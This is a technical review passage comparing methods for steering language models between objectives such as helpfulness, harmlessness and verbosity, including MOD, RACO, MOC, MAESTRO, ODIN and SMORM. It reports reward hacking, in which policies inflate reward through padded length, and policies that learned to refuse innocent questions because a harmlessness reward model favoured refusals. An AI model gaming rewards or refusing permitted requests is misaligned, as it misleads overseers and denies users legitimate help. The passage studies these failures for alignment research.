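Choosing an expert at random for each request would beat all four adaptable baselines on Chebyshev distance, so beating them on this measure is weak evidence of reaching trade-offs that weighted sums miss. Kong and colleagues don't report this random baseline, but Evolutionary Soups beats it too, so its gain is real. However, a Chebyshev distance of 0.20 at equal weights means that the selected gate scores about 0.59 or more on both objectives. Its weighted sum is therefore also at least 0.59, compared with about 0.51 for either expert, so it would rank above both under a weighted sum. The method seems to have pushed the front outwards here, which doesn't depend on finding an answer like B.

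An experiment that removed parts of the method supports this reading. On Llama 2, a version that used evolution but applied the same mixture at every layer reached a hypervolume of 0.65, against 0.81 for the full method and 0.60 for the gate trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the gain on that model therefore seems to come from letting the mixture vary by layer. On a Qwen2 model the differences were much smaller (0.87, 0.89 and 0.85, in the same order). The search used the same reward models that scored the results, although a separate language-model judge gave largely matching judgments on a sample of answers.

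One of the paper's examples shows why average scores aren't enough. For a question about how to hack a computer network, the most helpful answer scores (0.91, 0.18) for helpfulness and safety, and a bare refusal scores (0.30, 0.79). Choosing between them at random averages about (0.61, 0.49) but gives hacking advice half the time. A balanced answer, which declines and points to legitimate security resources, scores (0.65, 0.74). With equal weights it has the highest weighted sum, 0.70 against 0.55 for each of the others, so a weighted sum can find a good compromise when one exists.

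### Directions depend on units

The same direction can ask for different things depending on how the developer scales the scores. Suppose a developer doubles the verbosity scale, from 0–100 to 0–200. In the old units, a user who enters ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ now gets

0.8 × helpfulness − 1.2 × verbosity.

Dividing ⟨0.8, −1.2⟩ by its length, 1.44, gives ⟨0.55, −0.83⟩. The user entered the same numbers, but the angle has moved from −37° to −56°, which is outside DPA's training range. At ⟨0.95, −0.31⟩, doubling the scale would change the choice among the first section's answers from B to C.

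DPA's documentation is inconsistent about the scale. One HelpSteer level is worth 25 points on the 0–100 scale that Wang and colleagues describe, but 20 points in RLHFlow's repository. If only the verbosity scale differed, −45° under the repository's conversion would correspond to −39° under the paper's.

Giving both scores the same range doesn't make their points equally important either. If the sampled answers differ by 10 points in helpfulness and 40 in verbosity, verbosity will usually decide the ranking at equal weights. Dividing each score by its standard deviation would correct this, but the meaning of a direction would then depend on which answers the developer used to calculate the standard deviations. Kong and colleagues set the ends of each scale from the lowest and highest results among the methods they compared, so adding one very poor method could change which gate is best at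 "equal" weights. A later section covers related problems with normalising rewards during reinforcement learning.

### Correlated scores and uneven steps

Changing the weights in a direction has little effect when the two objectives a user wants are strongly positively correlated, as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2. In *Harmony Harness*, the search on one benchmark ended with a single design that was best on both objectives, so there was no trade-off to control.

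DPA has the opposite situation, because helpfulness and verbosity rise together but the user wants only one of them. If helpfulness were an exact linear function of verbosity, the longest answer would win at every angle up to some threshold and the shortest would win beyond it. The closer the scores are to a straight line, the fewer directions select anything in between. Changing only B's verbosity in the example shows this:

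| B's verbosity | Angles at which B wins | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | −16.0° to −31.0° | 15.0° |
| 50 | −18.4° to −26.6° | 8.1° |
| 54 | −21.0° to −23.8° | 2.8° |
| 56 | ties with A and C at −22.6° | 0° |
| 60 | none | none |

With a verbosity of 54, B would win for only about 6% of the directions that DPA samples in training. Training would include few examples of when to give B, and users could easily miss a direction that favors it.

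Equal steps in angle also needn't produce equal changes in the answers. Jiang and colleagues describe this with a "traversal speed", the rate at which the best outcome moves along the front as the weights change. As an illustration, take a policy that chooses only between A and C, with both equally likely under the reference model and a KL penalty of β = 5. The best policy gives A with probability σ((R_A − R_C)/5), where R_A and R_C are the two totals:

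| Angle | Probability of A | Average verbosity | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 79.6 | – |
| −9° | 96% | 77.3 | −2.3 |
| −18° | 74% | 64.4 | −12.9 |
| −27° | 27% | 36.2 | −28.2 |
| −36° | 5% | 22.8 | −13.4 |
| −45° | 1% | 20.4 | −2.4 |

Nearly half of the total change happens between −18° and −27°, while the first and last steps have almost no effect. A user who tried only small penalties might conclude that the control doesn't work.

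Jiang and colleagues address this by choosing weights whose solutions are evenly spaced along the front. The same conversion could give users a slider that shows their position on the front. In this example, the marks for a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from A to C would fall at about −18°, −23° and −27°. On a curved front, these positions would still depend on the units, because doubling the verbosity scale changes each stretch's share of the front's length.

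## Other ways to give users control over the trade-off

DPA puts the user's preference into the prompt. Developers can also apply the preference to a model's parameters, to the probabilities of the next token, or to the loss during training. The choice affects how many models they must train and whether a user can pick a new trade-off afterwards. The simplest approach, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), trains a separate policy for every set of reward weights, so offering eleven trade-offs takes eleven training runs. Most of the methods below try to get similar results with fewer runs.

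### Averaging parameters

Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups in 2023. The developer starts from one model and trains a copy for each objective, for example one on helpfulness alone and one on harmlessness alone. For weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1, the parameters of the merged model are

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_kθ_k.

For a mix of 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, each parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times its value in the first copy plus 0.3 times its value in the second. The merged model answers as fast as an ordinary one, but changing the percentages requires a new merge.

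Averaging the parameters of two copies of a network does not average their behaviour, because a network multiplies parameters together. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b. With (a, b) = (1, 4) or (4, 1), it multiplies the input by 4, but with the average, (2.5, 2.5), it multiplies the input by 6.25. The error nearly disappears when the copies have similar parameters. Averaging (2, 2.1) and (2.1, 2) gives 4.2025 instead of 4.2. This helps explain why the copies have to start from the same model.

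Bone Soups, a 2025 variant, trains each copy on a skewed mixture of the objectives, such as 70% and 30%, and adjusts the merging weights to match. The method can be sensitive to the choice of mixture. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that the front collapsed at some settings, including the 60% that the Bone Soups paper suggests as best.

### Combining token probabilities

A second approach leaves the trained models alone and combines their probabilities while they generate an answer. It relies on a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For one prompt and one direction v, let R(y) = vᵀr(x, y). The objective is

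Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible answers. Now define

π_v(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π_v(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for R(y) in the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_v).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_v, so the best policy is π_v ∝ π_ref · exp(vᵀr/β). The previous section used this formula to calculate how often a policy would give answer A at each angle.

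*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) presents multi-objective decoding (MOD), which uses the formula to avoid training on mixtures. Suppose a developer has trained one expert per objective, all with the same β and reference model. If training succeeded, expert i is π_i ∝ π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β), so exp(rᵢ/β) is proportional to π_i/π_ref. Putting this into π_v gives

π_v ∝ π_ref · (π₁/π_ref)^(v₁) · … · (π_k/π_ref)^(v_k).

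When the weights add up to 1, π_ref cancels and leaves π₁^(v₁) · … · π_k^(v_k), a weighted geometric mean of the experts. Any such mixture can therefore be computed from the experts alone.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so MOD combines the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose the next token is either "Sure" or "Sorry", and the two objectives have equal weight:

| Token | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Geometric mean | Rescaled |
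|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

This shortcut is approximate because it ignores how much the experts' predictions will differ later in the answer. Suppose both experts give openings A and B a probability of 0.5. After B, they give identical probabilities for how to continue. After A, there are two possible continuations, to which one expert gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Applying the formula to whole answers gives B a probability of 0.625, but applying it token by token gives 0.5. MOD can keep several candidate beginnings and compare their scores, which should reduce the error.

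MOD takes only non-negative weights that add up to 1, so a user who wants brevity needs an expert on conciseness. The weights ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ would also work in principle if the reference model stayed in the formula with an exponent of 0.8, but the negative exponent would mean dividing by the verbosity expert's probabilities. A nonsensical token could then get a large boost just because that expert hardly ever produces it. MOD is also slow because every token requires a pass through every expert.

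*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps one frozen model and replaces the experts with reward models that score unfinished answers. An ordinary weighted sum would add w_j·q_j to a candidate token's total, where w_j is the weight on objective j and q_j is the token's score on it. In the paper's method, CAGE, each objective is a player in a game and chooses a bonus between zero and w_j·q_j. The researchers prove that the game has a single equilibrium policy. With J objectives, this policy maximises the usual weighted sum with a KL penalty J times as strong, plus an extra penalty for making any token much less likely than before. It therefore stays closer to the frozen model than the ordinary weighted sum would, but it requires solving an optimisation problem for every token.

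### Changing the loss

The formula for π_v also shows why DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. With a single reward, rearranging the formula gives r(y) = h(y) + β log Z, where h(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Both answers in a comparison have the same Z, so β log Z cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss is −log σ(h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues in 2024, makes h stand for a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Solving for r₁ gives (h − w₂r₂)/w₁, apart from a constant, so the loss on comparisons for the first objective is

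−log σ([h(chosen) − h(rejected) − w₂(r₂(chosen) − r₂(rejected))] / w₁).

A separate reward model supplies r₂. Suppose raters compared two answers for helpfulness, the weights are equal, and training has just begun, so h is the same for both answers. If the chosen answer scores 2 points lower on harmlessness, the expression inside σ is 2, and the loss pushes the model only weakly towards that answer. If it scores 2 points higher, the expression is −2, and the push is about seven times as strong.

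MODPO's loss includes the weights, so each new trade-off needs another policy. The paper that introduces RACO, described next, says MODPO also needs new reward models for different weights. But *Which Preferences to Train On?* says developers can reuse the same reward models, and the formula supports this, because the weights only multiply the scores those models produce.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use no reward models in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Their method, RACO, calculates a DPO loss for each objective from comparisons on that objective. For the conciseness objective, they didn't need raters because they could label the shorter summary as the winner.

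The obvious way to train on several losses is to use a weighted sum of their gradients, g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, but this can make one loss worse. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1) give g₀ = (0.6, 0.2). A small step of size η against g₀ lowers the first loss by 0.6η and raises the second by 0.4η. RACO adds a correction to g₀ of length c‖g₀‖, with c below 1, that favours the objective the step helps least. With c = 0.4, the correction points along g₂ and the new gradient is about (0.42, 0.38). A step against this gradient lowers the first loss by 0.42η and raises the second by only 0.04η.

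RACO limits each objective's share of the correction to the user's weight for that objective, so that the correction doesn't favour a less important one. But it then rescales the correction to its full length, which partly undoes the limit. In the example, the second objective's share falls from 1 to 0.2, but the direction doesn't change because the correction contains no other objective. If the shares were 0.4 and 0.6, the limit would leave the first at 0.4 and reduce the second to 0.2. After rescaling, the second objective would still have a third of the correction, more than its weight of 0.2.

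RACO also stops only at points where ordinary weighted training would stop. Its correction is always shorter than g₀, so its steps shrink to zero only where g₀ does. Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to such points. It may reach a better one than ordinary training does, but its objective is still the weighted sum of the losses.

A test of RACO used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved the measures of both quality and conciseness, while two other reward-free methods improved only the quality measure. These measures compare the probabilities that the policy assigns to existing summaries. A short text tends to have a higher probability because it has fewer tokens, so measuring the length of newly written summaries would have been better.

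In a second test, on safety, GPT-5.1 compared answers from four models trained with RACO and with the other two methods. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. At equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%. GPT-5.1 had instructions to put harmlessness first, so these results don't show whether the policies trained with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 followed that weight. Users also can't change the weights after training.

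### Targets and weights in the prompt

Two methods from 2024 put the desired result in the prompt, much as SteerLM does. In Rewards-in-Context (RiC), the developer scores existing answers, writes the scores into the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model then generates new answers, and the developer trains it again on those that score well. RiC requires the range of each score to turn a user's weights into target scores, and these targets may be unattainable. In Controllable Preference Optimization (CPO), by Guo and colleagues, the prompt specifies a level for each objective, and an extension of DPO trains the model to provide it.

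Two methods from 2026 put weights in the prompt, as DPA does, but use PPO instead of selecting answers. The first is Multi-Objective Control (MOC), from He and colleagues. Its objective is a weighted sum of rewards minus a penalty that applies when the average reward vector is too far from the vector of weights. At each step, the algorithm sets how much the reward and the penalty count, to try to improve both.

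Matching rewards to weights is an odd goal, because they are different kinds of quantities. MOC rescales each reward so that the recent average becomes 1 and one standard deviation becomes 0.5. Taken literally, a weight of 0.5 then sets a target one standard deviation below the average reward, and a weight of 0 sets a target two standard deviations below. The penalty can therefore discourage quality. Yet when He and colleagues removed it from a Qwen2.5-7B model, the hypervolume fell from 10.9 to 6.3, possibly because lowering the less important reward spreads the results of different settings further apart.

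In their main experiment, He and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They tested eleven weightings of humour against helpfulness and of harmlessness against helpfulness. The table gives the hypervolume and Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of settings comes out in the right order.

| Measure | MOC | RiC | MORLHF | Rewarded soups |
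|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |
| Kendall's tau, humour and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau, harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

MOC's advantage is mainly in the quality of its answers on the first pair. Its control is no better than MORLHF's, although MORLHF had only five weightings to put in order. Control was much harder with three objectives, and the average tau fell to 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for RiC. MOC's hypervolume was 50.3, compared with 27.6 for RiC.

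In a later comparison by He and colleagues, MODPO reached a hypervolume of 3.7 and MOC reached 10.2. The comparison is unfair to MODPO because, to save computing time, they trained it only at equal weights. Its hypervolume therefore came from one point on the front, while MOC's came from eleven.

### What each method costs

In the table below, k is the number of objectives and N is the number of trade-offs that the developer wants to offer. The last column shows the number of passes through a policy per generated token.

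| Method | Where the preference enters | Policies stored | Training runs | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Training reward | N | N | 1 |
| Rewarded soups | Parameters | k | k | 1, after merging |
| MOD | Decoding | k | k | k |
| MODPO | Loss | N | N, plus reward models | 1 |
| RACO | Loss | N | N | 1 |
| RiC | Prompt, as target scores | 1 | 1, in stages | 1 |
| CPO | Prompt, as target levels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
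| MOC | Prompt, as weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MAESTRO | Prompt, as weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPA | Prompt, as weights | 1 | 4 rounds, plus a SteerLM model | 1 |

Storage may matter less than the table suggests, because the copies can be small add-ons to one shared model. The number of runs is also only a rough guide to computing time. On BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, *MAESTRO* reports 8.95 GPU-hours for its own method, 18.5 for rewarded soups, 20.1 for RiC and 101.9 for eleven MORLHF runs. On Anthropic's dataset, *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.5 for rewarded soups and 20.3 for RiC, so which of these two needs less computing time depends on the setup. DPA's 240 GPU-hours are not directly comparable, because its team used slower graphics cards and sampled 80 answers per prompt in every round.

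### Choosing which preferences to train on

MAESTRO changes the weightings it trains on as the policy improves. With two objectives, it draws them from a Dirichlet distribution with two parameters. At (1, 1), all weightings are equally likely. At (5, 5), most draws are near equal weights, and at (0.5, 0.5), most are near the extremes.

In each training step, the policy first answers eight prompts with weightings from the current distribution, and an adversary shifts the distribution towards the weightings that earned the lowest rewards. The policy then answers 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and PPO updates the policy on the results.

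An adversary is useful because a good average can hide poor results for a minority of weightings. Suppose a change to the policy raises the reward by 1 for 90% of weightings and lowers it by 1 for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training makes the change even if the 10% were already the worst served.

The team tested MAESTRO with Llama 2 7B and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the hypervolume, with the average reward for the weighting with the worst results in brackets. Panacea also trains on a fixed distribution of weightings, but puts them into the network's parameters instead of the prompt.

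| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 (0.29) | 5.54 (0.35) | 0.92 (−0.27) |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 (0.41) | 6.98 (0.67) | 1.47 (−0.18) |
| RiC | 6.60 (0.02) | 4.55 (−0.05) | 1.32 (−0.24) |
| Panacea | 7.72 (0.32) | 4.46 (0.20) | 0.79 (−0.62) |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 (0.76) | 8.87 (1.08) | 1.48 (−0.28) |

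The first two pairs use BeaverTails and show clear gains. On summaries, MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume is far smaller than the variation between seeds. At its worst weighting, it also does worse than three other methods do at theirs, even though the adversary is supposed to protect that weighting. The two summary scores barely conflict, which leaves little to trade off. When the researchers replaced the quality score with one that was almost unrelated to faithfulness, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every weighting.

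Part of the gain on BeaverTails could come from fitting the particular reward models used in training. To check this, the team rescored the same answers with different harmlessness and helpfulness reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while RiC's results fell sharply. On Anthropic's dataset, the new scores also showed that the original harmlessness model wrongly rewarded refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Policies with a high weight on harmlessness had learned to refuse such questions.

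A comparison of MAESTRO with three fixed distributions on Anthropic's dataset suggests that the choice of weightings matters. Among the fixed distributions, (5, 5) gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a larger advantage on humour and helpfulness. So a uniform distribution like DPA's is not always the best choice, but the paper does not test DPA.

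Rare preferences are less of a concern for DPA than for most methods, because its training covers a narrow range of directions densely. DPA is more likely to have trouble where a small change in direction changes the best answer, as with the medium-length answer in the previous section's example, which was best for only about 6% of directions.

MAESTRO's adversary might not find those directions, because a low reward can mean that no better answer exists. In the first section's example, the best total falls from 70 at 0° to about 18 at −45° because verbosity counts for more. An adversary using these totals would keep choosing −45° even if the policy already gave the best answer there. MAESTRO ranks each score within a batch, which puts the objectives on a common scale but doesn't measure how much the policy could improve. DPA could instead use the scores it already calculates to compare the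 average of its 16 samples at each angle with the best one, and train more where the gap is large.

MAESTRO also found that a shared policy may need a weaker KL penalty. A policy that ignored the weights in the prompt would be trained on the average weights, so with two objectives each reward would count half as much as in a policy trained on that reward alone. Halving the KL coefficient β restores the balance between reward and penalty. The fronts improved with this change, but it also let the policy move further from the reference model, which may explain part of the gain.

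### Do models respond in proportion to the numbers?

A proportionate response means different things for different methods. Users of RiC and SteerLM specify scores, so if a user requests 7, the answer should score 7. With MOC, MAESTRO and DPA, users specify weights, and the best answer can stay the same over a wide range of weights and then change suddenly.

Kendall's tau measures only order, so a smooth response and a sudden one can get the same score. It would be 1 for the previous section's example of uneven steps, because average verbosity fell at every step, however slightly. MOC's perfect scores show that its policy gets the order right, which is a weaker result than precise control.

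Cheng and colleagues argue that language models handle numbers in a prompt too poorly for fine control, so they replace the numbers with learned tokens. Their method, UC-MOA, uses a set of small networks that each turn a reward vector into a single value in a different way. A network's value never falls when a score rises, so to discourage verbosity, the developer would have to score conciseness instead. For each training answer, the developer finds the network that ranks it highest relative to other answers and adds that network's token to the prompt. A user can then give weights or rate a few sample answers, and the system picks the matching token.

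In a blind test, twelve volunteers compared UC-MOA's and RiC's answers to five prompts that asked for humour or help. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes. The researchers report this as statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats the votes as independent even though each pair of answers received twelve votes. With only five pairs, one or two unusually good answers could account for much of the result.

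The experiment also doesn't test the claim about numbers. The volunteers chose the answer that was better on both qualities, and nobody checked whether changing a number changed the answer by the right amount. UC-MOA differs from RiC both in using tokens and in how it values the scores, so a fairer test would replace only the tokens with numbers. Cheng and colleagues support the claim by citing studies of how language models handle numbers in general. A policy trained on thousands of examples of each weighting may not need much numerical skill, because it can learn what "97 and −26" means much as it would learn a new word.

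*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures the response to a request more directly. The researchers place texts in a space whose axes are qualities such as reading difficulty and formality, and ask a model to move a source text to a new position. They distinguish miscalibration, where the text moves too far or not far enough in the requested direction, from side effects, where it also moves in other directions. If a user asks for 0.4 more formality at the same reading difficulty, and the model adds 0.1 of formality and 0.3 of difficulty, the shortfall in formality is miscalibration and the added difficulty is a side effect.

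The tests covered several model families, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Miscalibration improved in newer or larger models within some families, but side effects were severe in all of them. Better prompts helped only slightly, even when they specified the desired level on a scale from 1 to 10. Choosing source texts to cover the space more evenly made little difference, so the result doesn't seem to depend on an unusual selection of texts.

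These general-purpose models had not been trained to follow such a scale, and newer ones may do better. Training helps with control. When a model without the preference training was given MAESTRO's prompts, its answers barely changed. A policy trained on one pair of objectives and tested on the other covered a range four to five times as wide, with only the prompt changed. Helpfulness belongs to both pairs, though, so the policy had already been trained on one of the two objectives in the test.

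Side effects are harder to rule out, because tests of steerable policies usually measure only the objectives the user controls. A DPA policy could shorten its responses on request by leaving out warnings or using more technical language, and a plot of helpfulness against verbosity might not show this. DPA's reward model also has outputs for complexity, coherence and correctness, which the method doesn't use. Plotting these against the preference angle would be a simple first check for side effects, though only as reliable as the scores themselves.

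## Reward hacking and score scales when several rewards are optimised

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. According to *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), its most common form in practice is verbosity, where answers get longer and look more detailed without getting better. A reward vector might seem harder to exploit than a single score, because a padded answer would have to look correct and coherent as well as helpful.

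### Are several scores harder to exploit?

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy can't maximise its total reward by, for example, improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity. But a weighted sum allows this if the gain in helpfulness is large enough.

If several scores measure roughly the same quality but make different errors, averaging them partly cancels the errors. The table shows the effect on best-of-n sampling in a simple model where quality and errors are normally distributed. The right-hand column compares the improvement in true quality with what a perfect score would achieve.

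| Scores averaged | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| One score, with errors as large as the differences in quality | 71% |
| Four such scores with independent errors | 89% |
| Four such scores whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 | 74% |
| One such score and one with independent errors three times as large | 53% |

The errors in a multi-objective reward model's scores are likely to be correlated, because the scores share a backbone and are often trained on labels from the same raters. Averaging the scores then reduces the error only a little, and adding one poor score can increase it.

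Even this model is optimistic, because in it a larger n never makes the chosen answers worse. Optimisation can also lead a policy to unusual answers on which the errors are much larger, and true quality then falls. ODIN cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

### ODIN's length score

ODIN uses a second score to absorb a known bias and then discards it. Its reward model has a quality head and a length head on the same backbone. If q and l are their scores, the main loss fits the sum of the two to people's comparisons:

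−log σ(q(chosen) + l(chosen) − q(rejected) − l(rejected)).

Another loss separates the two scores:

|ρ(q, length)| − ρ(l, length),

where length is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch. This loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third loss pushes the two heads' weights towards being perpendicular, so that they use different parts of the backbone's features.

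Suppose raters chose the longer of two answers, and it scores 1.5 higher on length and 0.2 higher on quality. The model already gives this choice a probability of σ(1.5 + 0.2) = 0.85, so the main loss has only a small gradient on the quality score. Without the length head, the probability would be σ(0.2) = 0.55, and the gradient would be about three times as large. Because the length head accounts for much of the preference for long answers, the quality head learns less of it. The developers then train the policy on the quality score alone.

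The team trained ODIN and an ordinary reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by people. Kendall's tau between reward and length was 0.42 for the ordinary model and 0.01 for ODIN, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the accuracy figures look different when the test pairs are split by which answer people chose:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer |
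|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people chose the shorter answer, ODIN still scores that answer higher less than half the time. As with ArmoRM's verbosity correction, zero correlation between reward and length over a dataset doesn't remove the effect of length from every comparison, though some of that effect may be legitimate.

Because GPT-4 favours long answers, the team plotted its ratings of the policies against their average answer length. At 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies were rated higher than the best policies of similar answer length trained on the ordinary reward, even when those were trained with a tuned length penalty. Eight students compared policies with similar average lengths and also preferred ODIN's.

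ODIN's method works only for biases that developers can identify and measure. They can easily measure length by counting tokens, but they cannot count flattery or unjustified confidence in the same way.

### SMORM

Zhang and colleagues add attribute ratings to the training of the reward model, whether or not the policy is later trained on the attribute scores. In their method, SMORM, one backbone f feeds a single-objective head w_S and a multi-objective head W_M. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the regression loss:

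−E[log σ(w_Sᵀ(f(x, y_chosen) − f(x, y_rejected)))] + E‖W_Mᵀf(x, y) − r‖².

The first average is over a dataset of comparisons and the second is over a dataset of ratings r. The two datasets can contain different prompts and answers, so a developer can combine plentiful comparisons with scarce ratings. Both losses update the backbone. Training on the ratings helps it distinguish qualities that a comparison combines into a single judgement, and training on the comparisons helps it rank answers correctly overall.

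The finished model can score an answer in three ways:

- SMORM-F uses only the single-objective head.
- SMORM-L takes the mean of the attribute scores.
- SMORM-M averages the scores from both heads.

SMORM-L averages the attribute scores, which gives every attribute the same positive weight. With HelpSteer2's attributes, an extra point of verbosity raises the reward as much as an extra point of correctness. NVIDIA's team gave verbosity a negative weight when it combined the same five scores. A positive weight seems a poor choice for a method meant to prevent reward hacking.

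Joint training did improve both heads on RewardBench. For these results, Zhang and colleagues used 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset and the ratings from HelpSteer2:

| Base model | Comparisons only | SMORM-F | Ratings only | SMORM-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Guessing would give about 50, so the small model trained on ratings alone had learned little about which answers people prefer. SMORM was trained on both datasets, and some of its gain may come from having more data. Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that a 7B version with a gate like ArmoRM's beat NVIDIA's 70B HelpSteer2 model, 89.0 to 88.8.

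### What SMORM's theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM-F can work as well as SMORM-M. Let r_S be the single-objective score and r_M the mean attribute score. They prove that there are constants c and ε for which every prompt and answer satisfies

r_M ≥ c · r_S − ε.

A high single-objective score therefore sets a minimum for the mean attribute score. The proof assumes that the features are bounded and vary in enough directions for each head to have a unique best fit. It replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error.

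The most important assumption is a positive correlation between the two kinds of data. It concerns the vector

α = μ_Sᵀ Σ_M⁻¹ C_M,

whose entries must add up to at least zero. Here μ_S is the average difference in features between chosen and rejected answers, and Σ_M⁻¹C_M is the multi-objective head that regression would fit to the ratings. Each entry of α is therefore the chosen answers' average lead on one predicted attribute. If chosen answers lead by 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.4 on correctness but trail by 0.3 on complexity, the sum is 0.6 and the assumption holds. It could fail if the comparisons favoured harmless refusals while the ratings measured only helpfulness. A sum of exactly zero would also make c zero, and the single-objective score would then guarantee nothing about the attributes.

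For any c, the inequality holds if ε is large enough, because both scores are linear functions of the same bounded features. This would be true even for two heads trained separately on a frozen backbone. The bound is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. With c = 0.5 and ε = 2, for example, a single-objective score of 4 guarantees only that the mean attribute score is at least 0, the lowest possible rating in HelpSteer2.

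The theorem also gives no guarantee about true quality. If an unusual answer produces misleading features, both heads can score it too high while the inequality still holds.

According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both heads as the amount of data grows, because each task provides information about the shared backbone. The result assumes that the backbone has enough capacity to fit both tasks without bias, which may not be true of a 2B model.

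### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

Zhang and colleagues' main test of reward hacking used prompts from a different distribution than the reward models' training data. They started every reward model from Gemma-2B and trained it on Skywork80K, a dataset of comparisons. For SMORM, they added HelpSteer2's ratings, but only for samples that also appear in Skywork80K. The policy was another copy of Gemma-2B, which they trained with PPO on 20,000 prompts from Unified-Feedback and evaluated on another 1,000.

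They also tested best-of-n sampling with n up to 405. Its KL divergence from the original policy is given by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5 at n = 405. A 7B reward model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback served as the "gold" judge of the results. A reward model's own score rising while the gold score falls is a sign of reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues give the results as plots, which show these trends:

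| Reward model | Gold score with PPO | Gold score with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, which adds a text-generation loss to reward training | Rises | Falls |
| ODIN | Falls | Rises modestly |
| Separate single- and multi-objective models, scores combined | Rises steadily | Rises, but less than with the ordinary scalar model |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Rises most | Rises most |

Combining two separate models beat GRM and ODIN, but in best-of-n it did worse than the ordinary scalar model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak multi-objective model, which is plausible given how little the ratings-only Gemma model had learned. The multi-objective model had even less data, because its ratings were restricted to samples in Skywork80K. The separate models and SMORM used the same two kinds of data, so the difference in their results is good evidence for joint training.

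SMORM-F gives the policy only one score, yet it performed about as well as SMORM-M. This also counts against the idea that several scores protect a policy by forcing it to do well on each. The ratings seem to help mainly by improving the backbone during reward model training.

The gold judge is also a model. It is larger than the reward models it checks and was trained on the same kind of prompts as the test, so it should be more reliable on those prompts. But if it shares their bias toward long or confident answers, its score will rise as the policy exploits that bias. Plotting the gold score against answer length, as ODIN did with GPT-4's verdicts, would reveal part of this problem.

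When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with reward models based on Mistral-7B, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking, although SMORM still did better. The failures in the first test may therefore be partly due to its small reward models.

### Rewards with different scales

Reinforcement learning can also go wrong because of how it combines accurate scores. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

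A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up to get a single reward, R.

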